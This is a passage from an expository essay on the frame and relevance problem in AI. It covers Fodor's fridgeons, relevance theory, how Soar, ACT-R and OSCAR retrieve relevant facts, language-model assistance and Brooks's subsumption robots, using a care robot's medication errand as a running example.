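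Fodor made a similar argument about heuristics, which are quick methods that usually work but can fail. He argued that a reasoner with many heuristics has to decide which one to use, and before that, how to decide. Chow answers that the reasoner doesn't need to decide, because a few simple features of a problem can trigger a heuristic directly. A heuristic may also be part of the mind's fixed design, so that the reasoner just uses it.

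The same answer stops Dreyfus's regress. A robot that always treats an alarm as an emergency needs no broader context, though it will also clear the corridor on the day of the test. Dreyfus could reply that AI has always had this kind of success, in chess and in simplified worlds where the designers know in advance which facts can matter, whereas people cope with contexts that keep changing. He thought the solution lay in embodied skill, not better rules. His regress rules out a machine that must infer every context from a wider one. To argue against a machine that relies on cues, he needs evidence of how often the cues mislead it, which the regress does not provide.

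### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he turns it off, they all stop being fridgeons. Flipping one switch therefore changes an astronomical number of facts. If properties like this count, it is no longer obvious that most things stay the same when somebody acts, which was supposed to be what made the law of inertia reasonable.

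A logician can easily write down what the switch does to fridgeons, since one short axiom covers every particle. But Fodor questioned the justification for the law of inertia. The law holds only for a suitable choice of properties, and he wanted to know what principle excludes fridgeons from that choice. He made the same complaint about the sleeping dog strategy, which he considered empty until someone says what counts as a fact for the purposes at hand. In practice the programmer decides this case by case, and Fodor saw no principle behind the decisions.

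The Stanford Encyclopedia compares fridgeons with a puzzle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies only to green things before a certain time and only to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue, although the two generalizations disagree about what color emeralds will be later. Like the law of inertia, induction gives sensible results only with the right predicates. James Fetzer went further, claiming that the frame problem is simply a case of the problem of induction. His view is very controversial, and Dennett's robot with perfect probabilities is a good reason to reject it.

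Sperber and Wilson give a practical reason why nobody thinks about fridgeons. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, so the inference is not worth the effort. If you infer that some food is refrigerated, you can also infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these conclusions lead to others. People favour concepts with many consequences, usually because a causal theory connects them. Sperber and Wilson admit that a silly theory, such as astrology, can have many consequences too. They add that cognition mostly serves its biological function through roughly true theories, because these give an organism some control over its surroundings.

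This explains why people do not have the concept of a fridgeon, but it does not provide the principle that Fodor asked for, since a programmer cannot tell in advance from a predicate whether it will be useful to an organism. The care robot's designers have the same difficulty with ordinary predicates. They would not include fridgeons, but when they left "the patient has consented" out of their first list of fluents, they had no principle by which they could have known that it belonged there.

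### People miss things too

The most common response to the relevance problem is that it sets too high a standard. McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as happens to beginners at chess. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already based a theory of rationality on such limits. A person with bounded rationality decides what would satisfy her and searches until she finds it, rather than looking for the best option. Simon called this satisficing.

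Chow accepts that people satisfice, but he thinks the word explains very little. Saying that someone stops searching when she finds something good enough does not explain how she decides what is good enough or recognizes that she has found it, and both require judgements of relevance. It is also easy to limit a search in a useless way. A reasoner that considered only the top three items on its grocery list would always finish quickly but almost never think of anything helpful. People make mistakes, but they are right far more often than such a method would allow, and a theory has to explain their successes as well as their failures. Dennett similarly thought that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by checking their progress and remembering stories about fools who painted themselves into corners, but they still have to remember the right story at the right time.

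Bounded rationality does show that no reasoner has to find everything that is relevant. Some relevant facts are beyond anyone's reach. Jupiter's position may be relevant to how you should hold your hand when you pick up a glass of beer, but you can manage without knowing it. Chow also claims that people do not solve the problem of knowing what is relevant, and mostly do not even try. This is less startling than it sounds, because his standard changes. He first defines the problem as how a reasoner considers mostly what is relevant, but later treats a solution as a guarantee that the reasoner has missed nothing relevant. People fail by the second standard but do rather well by the first, which is the one a care robot would have to meet.

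### What an index can do

Internet search engines show that a system can search its information in a reasonable time without being encapsulated, although Fodor sometimes wrote as if it could not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a search for "banana" and "mandolin" takes a fraction of a second to return every page, out of several billion, that mentions both words. Samuels proposed that the mind might use similar methods, which would give it access to everything it knows without making it examine all of it.

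The usual reply is that a person has to think of the search words, and so decide that bananas and mandolins matter, before the engine's index is useful. Chow adds that real search programs work well because programmers have already decided what is relevant to what, so the programs' success does not explain how anyone makes such decisions.

On the hospital ward, however, the nurse's order gives the robot some of its search terms, because it mentions the patient and the tablets. A search for both would find the month-old refusal. It would also find last night's remark about the drawer, which mentions a patient and her tablets too. To this extent, an index is more useful than its critics allow. But the search would also return every dose the patient has taken, perhaps several hundred records, and the robot would have to pick out the refusal. It would miss the record of the nurse joining the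 ward last week, which mentions neither the patient nor the drug. The robot could also search for the nurse's name, but it would first need a reason to think that the source of the order might matter.

### Heuristics and the effort of thinking

Several philosophers have tried to specify which heuristics could select relevant information. Peter Carruthers turned to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's "fast and frugal" heuristics, which require very little information. Chow objects that these heuristics work best when someone must choose between two alternatives, or estimate a value, and knows little about the things in question. Most everyday choices involve more options, and people often know them well.

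Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, also sketched a larger design in which the mind consists of specialized modules and sentences of natural language combine their outputs. A "supposer" generates new sentences for the mind to try out, and principles for choosing the best explanation develop out of the abilities people use to interpret what others tell them. Carruthers argued that such a mind could run with a feasible amount of computation. But the proposal depends heavily on the supposer, because the mind would still need to suppose that the patient might have refused the drug before it could test that supposition.

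Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory is the most developed answer. It defines the relevance of a piece of information to a particular person at a particular time by two factors: its cognitive effect, meaning the beliefs it allows the person to form or revise, and the effort of processing it. Other things being equal, information is more relevant when it has more effect and takes less effort to process.

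They illustrate the definition with a lottery whose prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it has all the effects of the vaguer statement and more. It is also more relevant than a riddle telling her that either she missed the $500 prize or 49 is not the square root of 2207, but not both. The riddle is logically equivalent to the plain statement, so it has the same effects, but it takes more effort to work out.

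No mind could calculate effect and effort for every possible combination of facts, so in Sperber and Wilson's account it begins with whatever is easiest. It attends to what stands out in the surroundings and interprets it using the beliefs that come most readily to mind. This method would fail if salience and memory were random, but people notice moving objects more than still ones, sudden noises more than constant ones and faces more than feet, and on average these are the things that matter to them. Likewise, seeing a snake makes their beliefs about snakes more accessible than unrelated beliefs.

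The theory also offers an answer to what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem", which is when to stop thinking. Several lines of thought compete for a person's attention. A line that is producing more and more effects receives more effort, and one that has stopped producing them fades after a short grace period. This requires only a rough sensitivity to change, like feeling a heavy door start to move without measuring any forces. The process will sometimes abandon a promising idea too soon. Sperber and Wilson accept this, and remark that an individual's chances of making a great scientific discovery are extremely slim.

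They also concede that they have not solved the frame problem as Fodor defined it, though they doubt that he defined it well. In his 1985 summary, Fodor dismissed scripts, frames and special-purpose heuristics as "jumped-up habits", and in 2008 he described the appeal to heuristics as a typical way for cognitive scientists to avoid seeing how serious the problem is. His main objection is that a heuristic considers some information and ignores the rest, so something has to determine which information it considers. If that is a standard of relevance, the explanation is circular, because the heuristic was supposed to explain how relevance is determined.

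### Boundaries shaped by evolution and learning

Fodor's rejoinder succeeds against a heuristic that a programmer has written. If the care robot looks up past refusals before every delivery because a designer programmed it to, the designer has identified the relevant fact for it. Adding more such rules would not explain how the designer identified that fact.

Fodor's argument is much weaker against a heuristic that nobody designed. Suppose that some animals of a species notice objects rushing towards them and others do not, and that the inattentive ones leave fewer young. After enough generations, nearly every animal will notice such objects. The boundary between what they notice and what they ignore follows a standard of relevance, but no one had to know the standard to draw the boundary. Learning can do the same within a single life, when attending to one thing helps the animal and attending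 to another does not. Fodor was right that a boundary needs an explanation, but he was wrong to assume that the explanation must include a prior judgement about what is relevant. A history of successes and failures can explain the boundary without a circle or a regress.

Fodor could fall back on isotropy, the claim that any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other. Evolution may explain why people notice a looming object, but it did not prepare them to connect a football game with the beer in a fridge. Sperber and Wilson would answer that people learn such connections and store together facts that tend to be relevant together. This is plausible, but they admit that they have no theory of memory of their own. Without one, a defender of their view could explain any result by claiming afterwards that the right facts were stored together. Sperber and Wilson propose to guard against this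 with priming experiments, which test whether one idea makes another easier to recall. Until there is a theory of memory, the appeal to learning shows that the relevance problem may have a solution but does not provide one.

A robot has no evolutionary history, so it depends on learning or on its designers. To learn, it needs situations that recur and results that reveal its mistakes. If it drops a cup, the broken cup reveals the mistake. But if it brings a patient the drug she once refused, and she swallows it silently because she assumes the doctor insisted, nothing teaches the robot to check next time. Designers can supply the missing correction for the cases they think of.

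The robot also has to store what it learns in a memory from which it can retrieve the right things. Chow compares this memory to a large bookcase. If you want *The Hound of the Baskervilles* and the books are ordered by author, you start looking near the top, where Doyle would be. If they are arranged by subject, you move on when you see *Pride and Prejudice*, but *Murder on the Orient Express* is a sign that you are close. If they are in no order, no search method works well except by luck. Chow concludes that heuristics succeed in people because human memory is already suitably organized, and he thinks the real task for cognitive science is to discover how. He offers only what he calls a gesture towards an answer, a network of mental files in which activity spreads along connections of different strengths. In the care robot, activity would have to spread from this morning's order to a month-old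 refusal without activating most of the other ten thousand facts.

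## How symbolic architectures select what to consider

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed to model human thinking, already has a memory of roughly this kind. Records in that memory become easier to retrieve when something related to them is in working memory. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is similar in structure but serves mainly to build AI agents that can handle many kinds of task. *Introduction to Soar* (Laird, 2022) also analyses it as an architecture for general human-level AI. OSCAR, the third architecture, grew out of John Pollock's theory of how people justify their beliefs.

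All three exist as working programs, so we can follow what each would do with the care robot's errand. They have the most difficulty with a fact that matters for a reason that neither the designer nor past use has linked to the task.

### One decision cycle in Soar

Soar repeats a decision cycle, which *CogRec* (2025), a paper on a Soar-based recommendation system, divides into five phases. When the nurse tells the robot to bring a patient her tablets, one cycle might go like this:

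1. **Input.** Perception puts the order into working memory, along with the robot's position and the wet floor by the window.
2. **Proposal.** Soar compares the conditions of its if-then rules with working memory, and all the rules that match fire together. Some add inferences, such as that the order concerns medicine. Others propose operators, which are candidate actions, such as picking up the tablets or asking the nurse to confirm. Others state preferences, for example that picking up the tablets is better than asking if the order is clear.
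3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. **Application.** The rules for that operator change working memory, for instance by adding a command to close the gripper.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the motors.

*Score* (2023) explains that a rule in Soar can add to working memory and suggest operators, but only an operator can change what is already there. Soar can use thousands of rules without R1D1's delay because it keeps partial matches from one cycle to the next and processes only what has changed.

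The conditions of the rules therefore largely determine what counts as relevant. If the patient says "I've kept the others" and no rule tests for remarks like that, the sentence can stay in working memory throughout the errand without affecting anything. Some selection happens even earlier, because Soar has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out, and the builders of each robot must decide what sensor information Soar receives.

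### Cues and impasses

The month-old refusal is not in working memory when the errand starts. Soar keeps facts in semantic memory and snapshots of past working memory in episodic memory. To retrieve a record from either, a rule normally has to create a cue, which is a partial description of that record.

What the robot retrieves depends heavily on the cue. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, episodic memory returns the most recent episode that fully matches. If the cue includes only the patient and the drug, the robot may retrieve Monday's renewal of the prescription. If the cue also includes refusing, the robot will retrieve the refusal, but whoever wrote the rule already knew that refusals matter. The robot could step back from Monday through earlier episodes, but it would need a reason to keep searching.

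Soar can detect when its rules are not enough. The Soar manual lists three kinds of impasse: no new operator is available, several are available and the preferences do not determine which to select, or the selected operator cannot be applied for lack of knowledge. At an impasse, Soar creates a substate, a smaller problem that records the reason for the impasse, and runs the same decision cycle inside it. A substate can also reach an impasse, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that in theory this nesting can continue indefinitely.

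Suppose one rule proposes delivering the tablets immediately, another proposes checking the patient's records, and no preference selects between them. In the substate, the robot can search for refusals, find the one from last month and decide to ask the patient about it. R1 could not have done this because it could not recognize when it knew too little to decide.

But an impasse occurs only when Soar cannot choose or carry out an action. If the order is clear and one rule proposes delivery with no rule opposing it, Soar reaches no impasse and does no search. The robot delivers the tablets with no sign that anything is missing. A robot with a few rules that rarely conflict will have fewer impasses than one with many conflicting rules, although it may be overlooking more.

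A designer can improve on this with a general rule, such as "before giving a patient anything, look for whatever she has said about it". This rule would find the refusal and the remark about the drawer but miss the new nurse, as would an index search for the patient and her tablets.

### Activation in ACT-R

ACT-R also uses cues, but a record's history affects whether a cue can retrieve it. Each record, or chunk, has an activation, a number that estimates how likely it is to be useful now. Leaving out random noise and penalties for imperfect matches, the activation of chunk i is:

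Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

The base level Bᵢ depends on past use. The second term is spreading activation from the current context, where Wⱼ is the attention given to item j in working memory and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from j to the chunk. The base level is:

Bᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ⁻ᵈ)

Here tₖ is the time in seconds since the chunk's kth use, counting its storage as the first, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Each use adds to the sum, but its contribution shrinks over time.

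The refusal was stored once, 30 days or 2,592,000 seconds ago, so its base level is −0.5 × ln(2,592,000), or about −7.4. If the robot used the dosing schedule once, a minute ago, the schedule's base level is −0.5 × ln(60), or about −2.0. ACT-R retrieves nothing whose activation is below a threshold. Modellers choose this number, and we can set it at −3 here. The same calculation gives the following results for four records, each used only once:

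| Record | Time since use | Base level | Spreading activation needed to reach −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing schedule | 1 minute | −2.0 | None |
| Another patient's remark about saving tablets | 12 hours | −5.3 | 2.3 |
| The nurse joining the ward | 7 days | −6.7 | 3.7 |
| The refusal | 30 days | −7.4 | 4.4 |

The refusal therefore needs 4.4 units from the context. By convention, the attention weights add up to 1. If the robot's current goal contains two items, the patient and the drug, each has a weight of 0.5, and their links to the refusal must have an average strength of 4.4. If only the patient is linked to the refusal, perhaps because somebody recorded the drug under another name, that link must have a strength of 8.8.

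Links this strong are hard to get. A standard formula sets the strength at S − ln(n), where S is a constant and n is the number of chunks connected to the item. If the patient and the drug each appear in 300 records, ln(n) is 5.7, so S would have to be about 10.1. Models of laboratory memory experiments often use a value near 2. With S at 2, the refusal would stay below the threshold even if it were the only record connected to either item. Each link also weakens as the robot stores more records about a patient, so the patient becomes a less effective cue for retrieving any one of them.

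Frequent use raises the base level considerably. If the robot had reviewed the refusal every day, most recently a day ago, the base level would be −3.4, and the memory would need only 0.4 from the context. This suits a memory meant to predict what people will need, since most things nobody has used for a month are not needed today, but it is less suitable for a hospital, where a refusal may come up only once in a month and still matter a great deal.

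The threshold applies even if a designer has foreseen the problem. Suppose the robot has a rule that looks for refusals before every delivery. If the cue matches a record exactly but the record's activation is too low, ACT-R returns the same retrieval failure as it would for a patient who had never refused anything. The robot cannot check the activation to tell these cases apart, because ACT-R and Soar both hide such numbers from the agent's own reasoning. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* suggests that a failed retrieval could come with a "feeling of knowing" if the memory contains evidence that a retrieval is possible. The Soar group's publications include a 2022 paper by Justin Li and Bryce Boyle on modelling this feeling.

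The designer could instead lower the threshold to −8. The refusal would easily pass, but so would everything else the robot has stored in the last hundred days or so, and when several chunks fit a cue, ACT-R tends to retrieve the most active one. A vague cue such as "anything about this patient and this drug" would return the dosing schedule, whose activation is 5.3 units higher than the refusal's. Activation works as the logarithm of the odds that a chunk will be needed, so the estimated odds of needing the schedule are about 200 times higher than those of needing the refusal.

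ACT-R can also retrieve a chunk without a cue if the retrieval buffer is empty and the most active chunk is above a threshold. This resembles being reminded, but the robot would be reminded of what it has used recently. LIDA, an architecture based on global workspace theory, relies more on competition for attention.

Spreading activation can sometimes reach facts that a search for the patient and the drug would miss. If the nurse's name is part of the current goal, activation spreads to the record of her joining the ward. In ACT-R it spreads only one step, so it would not continue from there to what new staff tend not to know. In Soar it can spread several steps, up to a limit the designer sets. Allowing more steps finds less obvious connections but narrows the search less. If each record leads to ten others, four steps could reach all ten thousand facts.

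### Pollock's OSCAR

Pollock's *OSCAR* starts from the premise that any agent knows very little. A person can decide to adopt a kitten while knowing almost nothing about most of the world's kittens, but most AI planners of the time assumed complete knowledge of the relevant facts. An agent with so little information has to draw conclusions that it may later withdraw. Pollock called this defeasible reasoning.

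OSCAR recognizes two kinds of reason for withdrawing a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the original one. For example, if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that it is under red light undercuts that reason, although the object may still be red. Similarly, a nurse's order is a reason to believe that a patient should have her tablets. A doctor's note stopping the drug rebuts that conclusion, while learning that the nurse never heard about the refusal undercuts the order as evidence for it.

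Pollock claimed to solve the frame problem with reasons of this kind. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, he gave OSCAR a principle of temporal projection, a version of the law of inertia in which the reason for expecting a fact to persist weakens as time passes. If ρ is the probability that a fact stays the same for one unit of time, the strength of the reason after Δt units is (2ρ − 1)^Δt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pollock set ρ at 0.999 and admitted that the number was arbitrary.

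This decay suits an old refusal better than a law of inertia that never weakens. If the unit of time is a day, the refusal's support for the belief that the patient still objects has a strength of 0.94 after 30 days, or a probability of 97 per cent. If the unit is an hour, the strength after 30 days is 0.24 and the probability about 62 per cent. The robot would need evidence about how quickly patients change their minds, which OSCAR can use in place of the default rate.

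Temporal projection alone does not solve the Yale shooting problem, because it supports both the belief that the gun stays loaded and the belief that the victim stays alive. Pollock therefore added an undercutting defeater for causes. If an event is sufficient to change a fact, the fact's truth before the event is no longer a good reason to believe it is true afterwards. In his demonstration, OSCAR first concludes that the victim will be alive at time 50. It then infers that the gun was still loaded when it was fired at time 30, and withdraws the conclusion.

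Shoham's idea of preferring late changes gives the same answer here but fails in another case, which Pollock adapted from Henry Kautz. Someone leaves a car in a car park, returns to find it gone and learns that it was stolen at one of two times. If we prefer late changes, we must conclude that it was stolen at the later time, though we have no reason to favour that time. Pollock's defeater applies only where a causal law forces the change, so it does not lead to this conclusion.

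Pollock said that, as far as he knew, the result was the "first implemented fully general solution to the Frame Problem". This is a strong claim even about the logical frame problem, because temporal projection works only for suitable properties. Suppose the patient is in bed, so it is also true that she is in bed or in Paris. If the robot projects the "or" statement forward and then learns that she has got up, it can conclude that she is in Paris.

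OSCAR must therefore exclude some statements from projection, and Pollock admitted he had no theory of which ones. As a stopgap, he allowed simple statements, certain negations and combinations of these. Fodor's "this particle is a fridgeon" is a simple statement, so it would be allowed. Pollock rightly said that every theory of this kind faces the same difficulty, but the difficulty still makes his solution less general than he claimed.

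### What OSCAR looks for

OSCAR handles the relevance problem by using questions to guide its reasoning. The part that sets goals and adopts plans sends questions to the part that forms beliefs. OSCAR then reasons backward from the question and forward from what it knows, until the two meet. For example, it combines its beliefs P and Q into a new belief "P and Q" only if it is trying to answer whether both are true.

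This focus makes the search efficient. Pollock reported that OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem prover, on 212 logic problems that Geoff Sutcliffe chose as a challenge. OSCAR also solved 16 problems that Otter could not, and failed on three that Otter solved. But the premises of these problems were given, whereas the care robot has to find its premises itself.

When OSCAR draws a defeasible conclusion, it also searches for defeaters, or objections to that conclusion. If the designer has specified that a refusal undercuts a nurse's order, OSCAR will look for a refusal each time it relies on an order. Old records do not become harder to retrieve through disuse, as they do in ACT-R.

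However, OSCAR looks only for kinds of defeater that its reasoning rules describe, and not for all of those. Red-tinted glasses make colour vision unreliable, but so might countless other circumstances. To keep OSCAR from testing the reliability of its vision against everything it knew, Pollock made it respond to such a circumstance only if other reasoning had already brought it up, together with a known probability of error. He avoided R1D1's endless search by accepting that OSCAR would miss some defeaters.

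Even with a perfect list of defeaters, the search could go on forever, because there may always be another argument that the agent hasn't constructed yet. Pollock's agent therefore acts on the conclusions that have survived so far, and may withdraw them after more reasoning, even without new information. The order of its queue of unfinished tasks determines what it considers before it acts. Pollock wrote that it was "not at all obvious" what this order should be, and suggested giving priority to simpler formulas and more important questions. The care robot could therefore bring the tablets to the bed before it has considered the refusal.

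Pollock hoped to let the agent reorder its own queue, much as experience helps a mathematician know what to try first on a problem that defeats an equally bright student. This was the only part of the architecture he had not implemented. He also saw a danger in it, because an agent that controls its own attention can avoid thinking about objections to its favourite theory.

### Learning and larger knowledge bases

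Defenders of these architectures can reply that a robot can learn connections its designer didn't give it. Soar learns through chunking. When reasoning in a substate produces a result, Soar creates a rule that goes straight from the facts used in the reasoning to the result. If the robot once found a refusal this way and decided to ask the patient, it can do the same on the next similar errand without reaching an impasse. ACT-R combines pairs of rules that fire one after the other, but it has to re-create the combined rule several times before that rule replaces the originals.

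These mechanisms can preserve what the robot discovers about relevance, but the robot has to discover it first, and they can also preserve an oversight. Suppose Soar resolves the tie between delivering and checking by recalling that the nurse is authorized to give orders. The new rule may be "if an authorized nurse orders a drug, deliver it". That rule prevents the next tie, so Soar does not run the search that might have found the patient's refusal. ACT-R has a similar problem because combining two rules can remove the memory retrieval between them. After many successful deliveries, the robot may have a rule for this patient that no longer checks whether the patient still accepts the drug.

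Both architectures can also learn from rewards which actions work well, but *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* notes that new tasks may need new rules for computing those rewards. The patient who swallows her tablets in silence is also a problem for this kind of learning.

A larger knowledge base would supply connections that nobody made for this errand. If the robot knows that people sometimes save tablets to take an overdose, it could work out why the remark about the drawer matters, even if it had never met such a patient. Much of what people know about relevance is probably general knowledge like this, which applies to cases they have never seen. But the robot still has to bring the general fact and the remark together. In Soar this takes a rule or a cue, and in OSCAR it takes a line of reasoning that reaches both. In ACT-R, each extra record about a patient also weakens the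 links to the others, and doubling the number of records weakens each link by about 0.7.

### Adding a language model

Since 2022, researchers have used language models to supply some of the missing knowledge. That year, James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird published a paper on prompting a language model so that an agent can learn tasks with limited human help. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to turn ordinary-language descriptions into Soar rules. This makes rules easier to write, so a hospital could have many more of them, although someone still has to describe what they should cover.

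*CogRec* has Soar consult the language model at an impasse, when Soar lacks the knowledge to continue. The agent pauses and sends the model a description of the situation, and chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule. If the care robot could not decide between delivering the tablets and checking first, the model might suggest finding out whether the patient had ever refused the drug. Soar could use that suggestion as a cue to retrieve the record. The designer would not have had to think of refusals, so this is the best answer so far to the problem of finding a relevant fact that nobody has linked to the task.

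The robot requests help only when it reaches an impasse, so it gets none with errands that seem clear, which are the most worrying. A designer could have the language model review every delivery beforehand, though this would take more time. It would still help to give the model more than the contents of working memory, because a model given only facts about an order, a drawer and a wet floor has to infer what else may be on file.

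Chunking also makes the advice permanent. If the model's answer is that a nurse's order is sufficient, the new rule prevents the impasse that would have led the robot to query the model again. *CogRec* presents this as continuous learning, which is reasonable for a system that recommends products. A care robot would need some way to revisit answers it has stored as rules.

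## Reactive robots, embodied skill, emotion and the global workspace

Soar, ACT-R and OSCAR store facts and then have to find the relevant ones. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that stored hardly any. These robots avoided the logical frame problem, but they could not remember, for example, that a patient had once refused a drug. Other researchers have since proposed skill, emotion and competition for attention as ways to find what is relevant without searching through everything an agent knows.

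### Brooks's layers

Most robot builders of the time divided a control system into stages. The sensors supplied a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and the motors carried the plan out. The robot could do nothing until every stage worked. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the system by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, each of which includes those below it:

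| Level | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid touching things, whether they move or stand still |
| 1 | Wander around without hitting anything |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places that look reachable |
| 3 | Map its surroundings and plan routes |
| 4 | Notice changes in surroundings that usually stay the same |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world |
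| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust its plans |

The builders start with a layer of control for level 0, test it thoroughly and never change it again. They then add a layer for level 1, which can read the signals inside the layer below and replace some of them with its own. Brooks called this replacement of signals "suppression" and the whole design a "subsumption architecture".

In a care robot, layer 0 would move the robot out of the way of a running nurse. Layer 1 would give it a heading, so it would wander the ward without bumping into beds. Layer 2 would replace that heading with the direction of an open doorway, and layer 3 would replace the doorway with the next point on a route to the medicine trolley. Layer 0 would keep running throughout, so the robot would dodge the nurse on any of these trips.

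Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along fixed wires and share no memory. One of them, the Avoid module, treats every point the sonar detects as pushing the robot away. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The module adds these pushes to a pull in the direction the robot is heading and, if the total is large enough, steers the robot in the resulting direction.

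This arrangement also protects the robot when its reasoning is slow, because the lower layers still act sensibly if a higher layer produces nothing in time. A lower layer that backed away from ticking objects would have moved Dennett's R1D1 out of the room before it finished its proof, but the robot would have left its battery behind.

A robot of this kind does not face the logical frame problem, because it does not try to prove what is still true after an action. If it pushes a cup along a shelf, it has no stored position to correct and no stored colour to carry forward. When it next needs the cup, it looks for it. Erann Gat, who built robots at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains the slogan "The world is its own best model" in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) by pointing out that a robot that stores nothing about the world has no records that can become outdated.

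In 1986 Brooks's design still included stored models, with maps and plans from level 3 upwards. But the robot he had running only wandered around laboratories and machine rooms, and he hoped to build one that would map offices. By 1991, in a paper that Jordanous (2020) revisits, he was arguing for removing explicit representations from his robots.

### What sensors miss

A robot can check the world again only for things its sensors can detect. Gat describes how sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off it at an angle. A robot that remembered the wall would assume it was still there, while a purely reactive robot may drive into it. The patient's refusal is a harder case, because no sensor could detect it even in perfect conditions. A patient who refused the drug a month ago may look just like one who never did. Narayanan (2023) points out in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics* that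 a robot cannot decide on or react to something its architecture does not sense.

A robot can sense its surroundings accurately and still misjudge them. Gat quotes a critic of subsumption who found that very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. For instance, a patient with her eyes closed may be asleep, ignoring the robot or unconscious. Herbert, the most impressive subsumption robot, fetched drink cans from offices, but Gat found no record that it had ever completed the whole task flawlessly. By 1998, no other subsumption robot had matched it.

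Dreyfus, who had argued that classical AI faces a regress of contexts, also criticised Brooks's robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context or changing significance. Brooks recognised that priorities change, and wrote that when a robot inspecting a railway hears a train, getting off the track becomes much more important than checking the last ten sleepers. But in his architecture the designer settles such priorities in advance, by deciding which layer can suppress which. Dreyfus therefore seems right. Brooks showed that a robot can do a lot without solving the relevance problem, as long as someone else has chosen the features it responds to.

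### Putting a planner back on top

Many robot builders kept the reactive layers and added a planner above them. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, report that hierarchical designs are the most common choice. Gat describes a version with three components, which at least three groups developed more or less independently at about the same time. A controller connects the sensors to the motors and stores as little as possible. A sequencer selects which behaviour the controller should run and tracks what has happened. A deliberator does slow work such as planning and makes predictions.

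On the tablet errand, the controller would keep the robot clear of the walls. The sequencer would switch it from following the corridor to going through a door, and the deliberator would work out the order of the steps.

The deliberator plans with a description of the world, so the frame problem returns. Reiter's axioms can handle the logical part, but the robot must again find what matters among its stored facts. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner discuss a practical form of this difficulty. The number of statements in a logical model grows quickly in real applications, so modellers have to keep the model abstract, even though the robot needs fine detail to act.

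Engineers can restrict what such a system considers. Livingstone, a diagnostic program for NASA spacecraft, reasons only about the present state and the next one. This limit may work for diagnosing a faulty valve, but it would exclude a refusal from last month. KnowRob, a knowledge system for robots, leaves details in the robot's ordinary control data and turns them into symbolic facts when a query needs them. The robot then has fewer facts to keep up to date, but it still needs a reason to query for refusals.

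Something must also trigger the robot's deliberation. In ATLANTIS, Gat's architecture, the sequencer controls when the deliberator runs. Gat advises against having the sequencer do searches, because it has to keep up with events. If the sequencer has a reliable routine for fetching tablets, it may never call the deliberator, and then the robot won't consider refusing. Soar has the same weakness when an errand seems clear and no impasse occurs.

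### Knowing which situation one is in

The philosopher Michael Wheeler divided the relevance problem into two parts, which Ransom explains in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*. The intra-context problem is how to work out which facts, actions and consequences matter in a given context. The inter-context problem is how to work out what the context is. For example, having no milk at home matters to someone in a supermarket, but it stops mattering if an earthquake begins. Ransom compares this problem to that of a student who has memorized many formulas but has to recognize when a real situation calls for mathematics, and which formula to use.

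Once the care robot treats its errand as a drug delivery, a short checklist covering refusals, allergies, recent meals and the like would capture most of what matters. Ransom expects some collection of such shortcuts to solve the intra-context problem. But when a patient mentions that she has been saving her tablets, the robot is no longer just making a delivery. It has to recognize that she may be in danger, and the delivery checklist will not lead it to that conclusion.

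Wheeler and Dreyfus both looked for an answer in Martin Heidegger's philosophy. On a Heideggerian view, a skilled person usually sees things as already meaningful, rather than collecting neutral facts and then deciding what they mean. A carpenter at work sees a hammer as something to drive nails with, and thinks about its weight or shape only when something goes wrong.

Dreyfus thought that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had shown how a brain could work like this. Freeman treated the brain as a dynamical system, one whose state keeps changing and tends to settle into certain patterns, called attractors, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Past experience shapes these attractors. When a patient turns away from a cup of tablets, an experienced nurse may hesitate because years of drug rounds have shaped how the nurse's brain responds. On this account, the nurse doesn't need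 to store or look up a sentence about refusals.

This account of skill is plausible for familiar situations, but it does not fully explain what happens when the situation changes. Dreyfus believed that people's background familiarity with how things behave lets them step back and figure out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he does not explain how. Wheeler proposed a system in which each component's contribution partly determines, and partly depends on, the contributions of many others. In such a system, a single remark about a drawer could change how everything else behaves, without a central program choosing the new context. But the system could also settle into the wrong pattern, so Wheeler needs a reason to expect that the remark will lead to concern for the patient and not to a search for missing stock.

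A Heideggerian could reply that the critics want a step-by-step procedure, when the view's main claim is that skilled people do not follow one. This may be a fair defence of the philosophy, but it is less help to someone building a care robot, who needs to know which components and connections will produce the right switch.

### The global workspace

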